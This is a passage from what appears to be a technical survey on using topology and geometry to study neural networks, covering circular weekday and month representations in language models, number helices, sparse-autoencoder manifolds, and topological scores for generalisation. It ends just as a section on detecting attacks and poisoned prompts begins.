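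The best-studied loops in language models are the circles of weekdays and months, and the researchers who found them did not compute any barcodes.

### Finding the weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to look for concepts that a single direction cannot represent. If the activations for weekdays form a ring, an SAE that can activate only a few features at once will probably learn many features that point to different parts of the ring, and neighbouring features will have high cosine similarity. So they clustered the features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the principal components. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. The days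 and months did the same in Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues used two clustering methods, one of which links all pairs of features above a similarity threshold and treats each connected piece as a cluster. This is single-linkage clustering, which is equivalent to dimension 0 of a barcode. But no step tested for loops, and they recognised the circles by looking at plots.

They also defined when a feature truly needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation of the axes, it splits into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude may be independent, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, are never active together. A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible.

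Real data rarely meet such a definition exactly, so they measure degrees of it. For a two-dimensional feature with coordinates a and b, the separability index is

S = min over rotations of I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one coordinate reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around some straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

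A long bar in dimension 1 doesn't show that a feature is irreducible. For seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, S is 1.95 bits, and the best line captures two of the seven. For four points at the corners of a square, S is 0, because neither coordinate gives any information about the other when the axes are parallel to the sides. Four seasons arranged in a square would therefore count as two independent yes-or-no features, even though their barcode contains a loop.

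Engels and colleagues had picked out three of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 by eye, and these ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two measures. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and aren't sure whether the models contain few or the search missed them.

### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Combining 7 days with 7 durations gives 49 weekday prompts, and there are 144 prompts for months.

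| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

They then changed the activation at the day's token. A linear probe, fitted to the top five principal components, mapped each activation to its day's place on a circle, (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced the activation with the average over all prompts, moved to Thursday's place on the circle. This erased everything else that distinguished the original from the average. If the model uses the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

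The measure of success was the change in the model's scores for the old and new answers, averaged over 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. This fits the zigzag barcodes of Gardinazzi and colleagues, in which a loop at the month's token in Mistral ended at layer 14.

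Engels and colleagues also report that the circle usually worked better than the top five principal components. That comparison is uneven, because when they replaced the five components they left the rest of the activation unchanged, and it may still have contained information about the original day.

The probe is a more serious concern. The average activations for the seven days of the week vary in at most six independent directions. If all five of the probe's inputs varied with the day, the probe could reproduce, on average, five sixths of the variance of any arrangement of the days, including a scrambled one. A successful intervention with this probe therefore shows that the model uses information about the day in those five dimensions, but it is weaker evidence that the days need to be in a circle.

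A follow-up experiment is more convincing. Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention at layer 8 of Mistral using only the plane they had found by clustering SAE features. A probe confined to this plane can stretch, skew or rotate it, but it can't put scrambled days in order. The old answer's score minus the new answer's averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the five-dimensional probe (lower is better). When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the plane probe still averaged −2.32, while the five-dimensional probe had almost no effect (0.03). So a circle found without weekday labels influences the model's answers.

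They also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. This doesn't show how the model computes its answer. To add two days, it might rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, or it might have learned a separate answer for each combination of day and duration, and either method could divide the plane into sectors.

### Numbers on a helix

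Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models that add numbers from 0 to 99. They used PCA and Fourier analysis, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves. In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and their first principal component grew roughly linearly. They added a period of 100 and described the activation for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix.

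For the causal test, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with an approximation of the activation for *a*. They then measured how much this raised the score of the right answer for *a*. The table shows the best layer for each task, with nine terms in the polynomial and nine principal components.

| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
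|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation, and the principal components recovered 73%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, which answers the objection about flexible probes in the case of numbers. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the entire activation. The helix did worse than principal components on three of the other tasks, so these models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures.

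Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. In GPT-J, attention heads carry both helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles.

That missing step matters because more than one algorithm can use a circular input. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) studies small networks trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. In the "Clock" algorithm, the combined activation depends only on a + b, so the pairs (a, b) form a circle. In the "Pizza" algorithm, the network adds the points for a and b on the input circle as vectors. The sum has length 2 when a = b and length 0 when the points are opposite, so the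 pairs fill a disc. If the network instead keeps the two angles separate, the pairs form a torus.

| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Betti numbers suit this question because each algorithm predicts different ones. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks. In the first layer of a network that earlier researchers had classed as a Clock, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance for one frequency, and the points formed a disc. So PCA was enough here as well. The result makes the uncertainty about the combining step harder to dismiss, though it does not refute the account of GPT-J, a much larger model trained on general text.

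### Counts, positions and other open curves

Many of the curved shapes that researchers have found in language models do not close into loops. For example, a model has to count characters to break lines at a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a one-dimensional curve that represents this count and ripples through several dimensions, and it reports that many attention heads each produce part of the curvature. The ripples keep different counts distinguishable without needing a separate dimension for each. The paper also traces how several model components transform such curves to compute with them.

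Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Yedidia, who found that the vectors GPT-2 learned for token positions also form a curve, in this case a helix. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved surfaces in a model's activations that represent the mean and spread of its predictions for the next number. It argues that interventions should follow these surfaces instead of straight lines, but its experiments cover only numerical settings.

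An open curve, such as a smooth helix, has one piece and no loops, so it has the same Betti numbers as a solid ball. The helix's barcode, however, depends on how tightly it is wound. A densely sampled helix of radius 1 with turns 0.5 apart has a loop at distances from about 0.5 to 1.75, because the Rips complex connects neighbouring turns into a tube. With turns 3 apart, no loop appears at any distance. Persistent homology could therefore miss a shape that has passed a causal test.

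### Why a loop may go unused

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that the way people write about months is enough to produce a circle of months. They studied word embedding models, which learn one vector per word using only how often words occur near each other. Their main assumption is that, after adjusting for each month's overall frequency, how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so the adjusted rate is the same for January and February as for July and August.

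Such a pattern looks the same after every month moves forward by one. Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors must share this symmetry. If θ is a month's angle, with 30° between neighbouring months, its coordinates along the principal components are proportional to

a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, and so on.

The first pair traces a circle and the others add ripples. If co-occurrence fades slowly with distance, a₂ is about half of a₁. The predictions matched the activations of a large language model as well as embeddings trained on Wikipedia. At moderate embedding sizes, the circle remained even when every sentence that names two months was removed, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

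The embedding models do no date arithmetic, so the circle cannot have formed for that purpose. A circle that appears only after training may still be a by-product of learning which words occur together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this reasoning to other symmetries and uses it to explain a spherical representation of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

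Even when a model uses the plane of a loop, it may use only one direction in it. For example, the direction from July to January is enough to tell whether a month is in winter or summer. April and October have the same value along that direction, so moving an activation from one to the other would not affect this task, even though the point cloud still contains the complete ring.

GPT-2 shows that a model can encode a structure without using it to solve a related task. It has clear circles for days and months, but its answers to the date questions are no better than guesses. It may use the circles for something else, such as predicting which month a text will mention next. Engels and colleagues also cite Hanna and colleagues' finding that a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 had no causal role.

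### Searching with persistent homology

*Hidden Holes* (2024), an early application of persistent homology to language models, counts the holes in the models' activations as a measure of complexity. These counts do not show what any particular hole encodes.

The blog post *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* makes a more direct attempt to replace the visual inspection in Engels and colleagues' method. It clusters GPT-2's SAE features, rebuilds activations from each cluster and reduces them to 20 principal components. It then gives each cluster a "ring score", which is high when one loop lasts much longer than all the others. One version of the score uses persistence relative to the size of the point cloud, and another uses the ratio of death to birth.

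The search did not recover the circles of days, months or years. One high-scoring cluster responded mostly to the truncated beginnings of texts, often the letter "E", and its plots showed several small loops. The p-values were as low as 0.005, but they came from comparing clusters with each other, so some clusters must score in the top 5% even if none contains a ring.

The author suspects that one million tokens of text were too few, and also blames the use of a ready-made SAE. But Engels and colleagues also used ready-made SAEs for GPT-2, so the SAE alone isn't enough to explain the result. The shape of the point cloud may be part of the problem. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as slices of a cone, because the radius grows with the strength of the features. If weak activations fill the cone down to its tip, any loop around it can shrink to a point there, so the cone has no hole.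 Keeping only strong activations, or dividing each activation by its strength, might make the ring detectable.

Finding a loop does not show what it encodes. Persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology, helps by giving each point an angle around a detected hole. It assigns a number to every edge so that the numbers add up to zero around each filled triangle but to one full turn around the hole. It then spreads the turn as evenly as possible across the edges. For the hexagon, each side gets one sixth of a turn, so the corners are at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. Neuroscientists use this method on brain recordings, and *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for that field, includes it.

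An angle still has no meaning until someone compares it with a known quantity. Grande and Meilă automate this comparison in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026). The analyst supplies candidate variables, such as head direction or the rotation of a chemical bond, and the program finds which of them wind around the detected loops. It also reports loops that no candidate explains. They tested it on artificial data, molecular simulations and recordings of neurons, but not on language models. For a language model's activations, the candidates could be the weekday, the month or the hour.

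### Several SAE features on one curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three ways SAEs might represent a curved shape. In compact capture, a small fixed set of features serves as coordinates for the whole shape. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the shape, as if every weekday had a separate feature. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches.

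In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution, where rebuilding a shape well takes many more features than the shape has dimensions. On the curve for years, some features were active for one year in every ten and others indicated the decade. On the temperature curve, a feature labelled as cold weather was active at one end and one labelled as extreme heat at the other. Each label is reasonable, but none of them shows that the temperatures lie on a curve.

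To find the features that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones are active at the same time. If sᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, they fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The hᵢ account for how often each feature is active, and the Jᵢⱼ for direct links between pairs. A strongly negative link is as informative as a positive one, because features for Monday and Thursday may belong to the same ring yet never be active together. In a small test with three features each for days, colours and temperature, these links separated the groups well, while cosine similarity did not. This need not contradict Engels and colleagues, because single linkage can group a ring's features by linking neighbours, even when features on opposite sides are dissimilar.

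The method, which does not use persistent homology, recovered known shapes for temperature and colour when applied to a whole SAE, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations in straight lines between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This is evidence that the activations carry the concept, but only weak evidence that the model uses the curve, because a small enough step in any direction changes the output smoothly.

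### A test that would settle a case

For weekdays, a decisive test would check whether, for all 49 prompts, moving the activation forward by k days on the circle moves the answer forward by k days. Researchers would fit the circle on some prompts and test it on others. They could also leave one day out of the fit and check whether the model still responds correctly when the activation is moved to where that day should be.

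They would also need to remove the circle and see whether the model fails. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for a single direction that separates languages. If h is an activation, μ the average activation and d a direction of length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d.

For a circle, the same subtraction applies to two perpendicular directions. The paper also reports steering along random directions, scaled to produce a change of the same size, to check whether any large disturbance has the same effect. The table lists this and the other controls needed to test a loop.

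| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Move by the same distance in a random plane | Any disturbance of that size changes the answer |
| Fit a circle to the days in scrambled order | The probe can fit any arrangement |
| Replace the same number of principal components, treating the rest of the activation identically | The plane works only because it holds much of the variance |
| Move along one direction of the plane at a time | The model uses a line and not a loop |
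| Remove a random plane instead of the circle's plane | Removing any plane does the same damage |
| Run an unrelated task after the intervention | The intervention damages the model in general |

Kantamneni and Tegmark's scrambled-order test and their removal of the helix are two of the most important controls. If scrambled circles work equally well, the model uses the identity of each day but not the days' order around the circle. If moving the circle changes the answers but removing it does not, the model probably has a second source of information about the day.

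### When nobody knows the shape in advance

All the successful causal tests above started from a guess about which concepts would form loops. Engels and colleagues knew that weekdays repeat, and Kantamneni and Tegmark knew that digits do. A Fourier analysis needs the inputs in a meaningful order, and a circular probe needs a label for each point. Persistent homology needs neither, so it could be useful for concepts whose order nobody knows.

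Topological data analysis could also distinguish shapes that are hard to tell apart by eye. Two independent cyclic quantities, such as the hour and the weekday, could form a torus, and celestial objects represented on a sphere should enclose a void. But detecting either shape takes a far larger sample than detecting a ring.

A practical search would use barcodes to pick out candidate clusters of SAE features, check their loops with the significance tests and matched comparison clouds, and use persistent cohomology to assign each text an angle. People could then read the texts in order of angle, guess what changes around the loop, and test the guess with interventions. There seems to be no published case in which researchers used persistent homology to find an unexpected loop in a language model and then confirmed with an intervention that the model uses it.

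## Can topology measure training and generalisation?

A network can classify its training examples perfectly and still do worse on new ones. This difference in performance is called the generalisation gap. Engineers normally measure it with labelled examples held back from training, and several researchers have looked for a topological score that would make this unnecessary. Most of them analyse the network's weights, or the path the weights follow during training, instead of its activations. Most of these scores use only connected pieces, so they depend on a spanning tree and have to be compared with simpler statistics of the same numbers.

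### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treat each layer of a fully connected network as a graph. The neurons on its two sides are the points, and the weights between them are the edges. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest in the network, so the strongest connection has strength 1. Edges then enter the graph from strongest to weakest. When an edge of strength w merges two pieces, a bar of length 1 − w ends. The neural persistence of the layer combines these lengths:

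NP = (Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p), usually with p = 2.

The sum runs over the edges of the maximum spanning tree, which connects all the neurons with the greatest total strength.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, two outputs and weights 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first three edges each merge two pieces, and their bars have lengths 0, 0.5 and 0.6. All four neurons are then connected, so the last edge only closes a loop, which does not count towards the score. The neural persistence is √(0.25 + 0.36), or about 0.78. To compare layers of different sizes, Rieck and colleagues divide this by an upper bound, here 0.9 × √3 ≈ 1.56, which gives 0.50. A network's score is the average over its layers. It is high when a few connections are very strong and most neurons are attached only by weak ones.

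In networks with two hidden layers of 650 neurons, trained on MNIST 50 times for each setting, two common techniques raised the score. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised it less than dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Accuracy on test images was also highest with dropout and lowest with neither technique.

Engineers often stop training once the error on held-back data no longer improves. Rieck and colleagues' more practical proposal was to stop when neural persistence no longer rises, which requires no held-back data. They compared the two rules on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, under 625 combinations of settings. On average, their rule stopped half an epoch (half a pass through the training data) earlier and lost only 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

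They also tried the norm of all the weights as a simpler signal. It never triggered a stop, which they took as a sign that neural persistence captures information otherwise hidden among the weights.

### Shuffling the weights

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found that neural persistence depends heavily on how widely the weights vary, because the maximum spanning tree always includes each neuron's strongest connection. It also depends on whether the strong weights share the same neurons, which they call spatial concentration.

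For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, with four weights of 1 and five of 0.1. If the four strong weights join two inputs to two outputs, one of them closes a loop, so the tree leaves it out and needs two weak edges. The neural persistence is then about 1.27. If the strong weights form a chain through five neurons, the tree needs only one weak edge, and the neural persistence is 0.9. Both layers contain the same weights, with the same variance, so the difference comes only from how the weights are arranged.

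Shuffling a layer's weights tests this, because it destroys any arrangement but keeps the variance. If the score stays the same, the arrangement didn't matter. Girrbach and colleagues ran this test on 1,440 deep networks with two to four layers of weights, and on 60 linear classifiers, which have one. The deep networks covered three image datasets, two activation functions and four hidden-layer widths.

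In the linear classifiers, shuffling the weights changed neural persistence considerably, so their arrangement did matter. But among classifiers trained on the same dataset, a regression on the logarithm of the weights' variance explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence. Classifiers trained on the same images learn similar arrangements, which leaves variance as the main difference between them.

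In the deep networks, shuffling made a difference mainly in the first layer. A statistical test detected a change in 60 of 72 cases there and in none of the 144 cases involving later layers. The lack of detections in later layers is weak evidence on its own, because each test compared only 20 networks with their shuffled copies. The size of the change is more convincing, since it was mostly below 0.02, about as much as the score varies between training runs with different random starting points. Without any relevant arrangement in the later layers, neural persistence was again roughly linear in the logarithm of the variance.

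Girrbach and colleagues then used variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training. Training lasted two epochs longer on average, and test accuracy was slightly higher. Variance was also about as good as neural persistence at distinguishing networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation.

This weakens the argument from the failed weight norm. If a network's weights average zero, their squared norm equals their variance multiplied by the number of weights, so the two statistics should carry nearly the same information. The difference in results probably came from how each team rescaled the weights or defined the stopping rule. A topological score that outperforms one version of a simple statistic may still do worse than another version.

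### A score for the whole network

Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which deals with two weaknesses. To reduce the influence of variance, it first standardises each layer by subtracting the mean weight and dividing by the standard deviation. To avoid averaging separate layers, it looks at paths through the whole network. A path is only as strong as its weakest connection, and the link between an input a and an output b gets the strength of the best path:

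strength(a, b) = max over paths of min over edges of w.

If one path has connections of 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.6, their strengths are 0.3 and 0.5, so the link gets 0.5. The link strengths form a table of inputs and outputs, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for a single layer.

The new score no longer followed the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues concluded that it is still difficult to tell from weights alone how well a model generalises, or even whether training has converged.

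They had more success detecting corrupted images. For this task, they multiplied each weight by the activation it acts on, which gives a separate graph for each image. They compared this method with three others: an earlier topological method that uses the trees of individual layers; MAGDiff, which uses the final layer's weighted activations without a tree; and one that uses the network's output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each method detected corruption in batches of 100 MNIST images.

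| Method | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Blackened pixels | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 65.0 | 47.8 | 66.8 | 7.2 |
| MAGDiff | 51.3 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 15.6 |
| Layer-by-layer trees | 37.2 | 21.3 | 62.3 | 12.4 |
| Layer-by-layer trees, standardised | 75.1 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 18.5 |
| Deep graph persistence | 79.2 | 64.7 | 58.1 | 20.2 |

Deep graph persistence did best on noise and blur here, but worst on blackened pixels. On CIFAR-10, blackened pixels were one of its strongest results, with 79.9% detected, compared with 58.8% for the next-best method. It was worse than the other methods at detecting rotated or enlarged images.

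In the table's results for Gaussian noise, standardising alone raised the older method from 37.2% to 75.1%, and also using paths through the whole network added only about four points. Paths without standardising reached 67.7%, so either change alone produced most of the gain. Nobody appears to have tried MAGDiff with the same standardising step, which would show whether the tree is needed.

Watanabe and Yamana (2021), in *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, extended the analysis of weights to loops. They argue that loops reflect how a network combines features, and that a network that detected each feature separately would have few loops. Their barcodes changed when a network had more neurons than it needed and when the task was harder. Extra neurons and harder tasks may also change the spread of the weights, so these barcodes need the same shuffling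 test.

### The dimension of a training path

A network usually learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. Each step uses a random batch of training examples, and a number called the learning rate controls how large the step is. The weights after each step are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so training traces a path through that space. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* that the dimension of this path predicts the generalisation gap.

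They estimate the dimension from the length of minimum spanning trees. If n points are spread evenly over a unit square, neighbours are about 1/√n apart, so a tree with n − 1 edges has a length of about √n. For points on a line segment the length stays near 1, and in a cube it grows like n^(2/3). For dimension d, the length grows like n^(1 − 1/d). Birdal and colleagues therefore take random samples of different sizes from the path, plot the logarithm of tree length against the logarithm of n, and fit a straight line. If its slope is m, then

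d ≈ 1 / (1 − m).

For example, if taking four times as many points doubles the length of the tree, the slope is 0.5 and the dimension is 2. If the length grows by a factor of 1.59, the slope is about 1/3 and the dimension is 1.5. Fractional dimensions are typical of fractals, shapes that look rough at every scale. On simulated random paths whose dimension was known, the estimates were close but slightly too high.

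The link to generalisation comes from a theorem. Suppose there are N training examples, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) never exceeds B, and it changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the weights move. For large enough N, with probability at least 1 − γ, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data satisfies

gap ≤ 2B √( [(dim + 1) · log²(NL²) + log(7M/γ)] / N )

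at every point on the path. With N = 50,000, B = L = M = 1 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.17 for a path of dimension 2 and 0.19 for one of dimension 3. A lower dimension therefore gives a lower limit on the gap, although not necessarily a smaller gap.

The constant M limits how strongly the path can depend on the particular training examples. If M were 1, the path would not depend on them at all, which is impossible for a network that learns anything. If log M were 5,000, the formula would give 0.65 for dimension 2, mostly because of M. Nobody knows M for a real network, so the theorem does not determine whether the dimension matters much in practice.

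The theorem also assumes that training follows a continuous path. Real training takes separate steps, and any finite set of points has dimension zero because its spanning trees cannot keep growing. The estimated dimension therefore describes how the recorded points spread out over a range of sample sizes, and the theorem applies only to an idealised continuous path. The experiments also measure the gap in accuracy, which jumps when an answer changes from wrong to right, so no finite L can satisfy the theorem's condition.

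Birdal and colleagues tested the idea on several image classifiers, using the last 200 training steps before convergence, or 1,000 for the AlexNet network. Networks whose steps had a higher dimension tended to have larger generalisation gaps. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the rank correlations between dimension and gap were 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. They also added the dimension of recent steps to the loss, so that training would reduce it. This raised the test accuracy of a small network, especially at learning rates where ordinary training converged badly. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

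### Learning rates and bad starting points

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested the prediction more thoroughly. They also tested a variant that Benjamin Dupuis and colleagues had proposed in 2023, which measures distance by how differently two sets of weights perform on the training examples:

ρ(w, w′) = (1/N) Σ |loss(w, zᵢ) − loss(w′, zᵢ)|,

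where zᵢ is the i-th example. This removes the need for L. Tan and colleagues trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes, then recorded 5,000 further steps after convergence. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap. The first two rows are for predicting house prices, and the others are for classifying images.

| Network and data | Dimension, straight-line distance | Dimension, loss distance | Norm of final weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
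|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

In every row, the norm of the final weights correlates more strongly with the gap than either dimension does. A larger norm goes with a larger gap for house prices but a smaller one for images, so the norm is not a universal predictor. The correlation for straight-line dimension has the same sign in every row. Within a single task, however, the norm would have ranked training runs better, and it requires only the final weights.

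The last column suggests another explanation for the correlations on images. A higher learning rate may both lower the dimension and improve generalisation, which would make the two correlate without any direct link between them. Tan and colleagues checked this with partial correlation. At each batch size, they removed the parts of the dimension and the gap that the learning rate could predict, then correlated what was left.

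For straight-line distance, a significant correlation remained in only about a third of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and batch size, and three of these correlations were negative. The loss-based version gave significant correlations in 17 of the 24, but seven were negative, all on the house-price data, where a higher dimension went with a smaller gap. The strongest support for the theory came from the seven-layer MNIST network, where the loss-based correlation stayed positive at all six batch sizes, although it fell from 0.82 at the smallest to 0.30 at the largest.

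In a second test, Tan and colleagues checked whether the dimension and the gap are statistically independent once the learning rate is known. They could not rule out independence for most batch sizes on MNIST. They usually could for house prices, but this gives the theory little support, because the remaining relationship is mostly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

They also tested whether the dimension is higher when the generalisation gap should be large. They trained some networks on randomly labelled images until the networks had memorised the labels, then continued with the correct labels. Networks trained this way generalise poorly. AlexNet's dimension rose, as the theory predicts, but for a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both versions of the dimension were lower than after a normal start, which would wrongly suggest that these networks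 generalise better.

Tan and colleagues also varied the width of a network. Neither dimension followed the generalisation gap. The straight-line version did follow the known, uneven change in test accuracy as a network gets wider, but this experiment used only three training runs per width. They suggest that real training may violate the theorems' assumptions, or that the term for dependence on the training data may outweigh the dimension. They found no pattern that explains when the measures work. Their experiments used only plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, to stay close to the theory.

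Newer bounds are meant to bring the theory closer to real training. In *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) introduced topological measures of complexity for algorithms that move in separate steps. These measures avoid the problem that a finite path has dimension zero, and the paper reports that they correlate strongly with the generalisation gap. The earlier dimension also correlated strongly with the gap until researchers controlled for the learning rate, so the new measures need to pass the same test.

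### Barcodes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on a narrower set of examples. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* follows the activations of four language models (Phi-3-mini, TinyLlama, Gemma 3 and Mistral) during fine-tuning on answers that people had rated as helpful, harmless or a mixture of both. The models have 1 to 7 billion weights, and only Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions.

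At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the last-token activation for 250 prompts per condition at five layers. They drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 points from each resulting point cloud and averaged 41 barcode statistics over them. Averaging avoids treating the overlapping subsamples as independent, which would make p-values far too small. The researchers measured how fast the topology was changing by computing the Wasserstein distance between the loop barcodes of successive checkpoints.

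The barcodes changed fastest in the first 5 to 20 steps, then settled. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, the changes were more concentrated in the first third of training than would be expected if the checkpoints were in random order. The three training goals were indistinguishable during this early burst, with p-values from 0.92 to 0.998 in the three models trained with several random seeds. The barcodes differed more between goals by the end of training, but that comparison used only one run per goal, so the difference could be due to variation between runs.

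Refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed at about 2–3% in the three models without instruction training, even though their barcodes changed. In Phi-3-mini, refusal rates rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training goal. A finer measure of behaviour, the change in next-token probabilities, also showed an early burst in the other three models. The barcodes peaked one checkpoint before this measure in five of nine comparisons and at the same checkpoint in the other four. Checkpoints were only five steps apart, so the barcodes gave at most a very short warning.

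The researchers also computed simpler statistics on the same clouds: total variance, mean distance between points, and how far the average activation moved. These showed the early burst too, but fell back to baseline, by about step 35 in Gemma, while the distance between loop barcodes stayed higher. The researchers conclude that persistent homology detects continuing reorganisation that the simpler statistics miss.

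That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that a slight random drift of the activations could keep the barcode distance high after the simpler statistics have settled. Changes in opposite directions cancel in an average, whereas a Wasserstein distance adds up the sizes of the changes. If 160 distances each rise or fall by 0.1 at random, their mean typically changes by only about 0.008, but the average size of the change is still 0.1. The average absolute change in the distances between points would therefore be a fairer baseline.

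### Regressing on simpler statistics first

For any new topological score, analysts can run a regression before interpreting it:

score = a + b₁ · log(variance) + b₂ · log(norm) + b₃ · log(spacing) + remainder.

Spacing is the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, which is closely related to the edge lengths of a spanning tree. For a dimension estimate, the relevant baseline is the rate at which spacing shrinks as the sample size n grows. This rate scales like n^(−1/d), so it gives an estimate of the dimension d without a spanning tree. For a score computed from a layer's weights, spacing has no obvious meaning, but shuffled weights can serve as the baseline instead. If variance and norm carry the same information, only one of them is needed.

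Only the variation that the regression leaves unexplained can count as evidence that topology adds something. Analysts should fit the regression on some training runs and check whether the unexplained part predicts the generalisation gap in others, with the dataset, learning rate and batch size held fixed. For the linear classifiers trained on a single dataset, log-variance alone would leave about 1% of the variation in neural persistence unexplained. That 1% could still be useful, but analysts would have to show that it predicts something.

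A large remainder isn't enough either, because it may be noise or may predict the gap in the wrong direction, as the loss-based dimension does for house prices. If the learning rate almost completely determines a score, networks trained at the same learning rate will have nearly the same score. The test then needs many more training runs, because a null result from a few could mean only that the scores varied too little to reveal an effect.

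## Can topology detect attacks and unreliable answers?

Companies that deploy language models want to know when someone is manipulating a model and when its answers are unreliable. A topological method could help if the model's activations take a different shape in those cases. This idea is easier to test than most interpretability claims, because researchers can label the attacks and errors in advance and count how many a detector finds.

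### Clean and poisoned prompts

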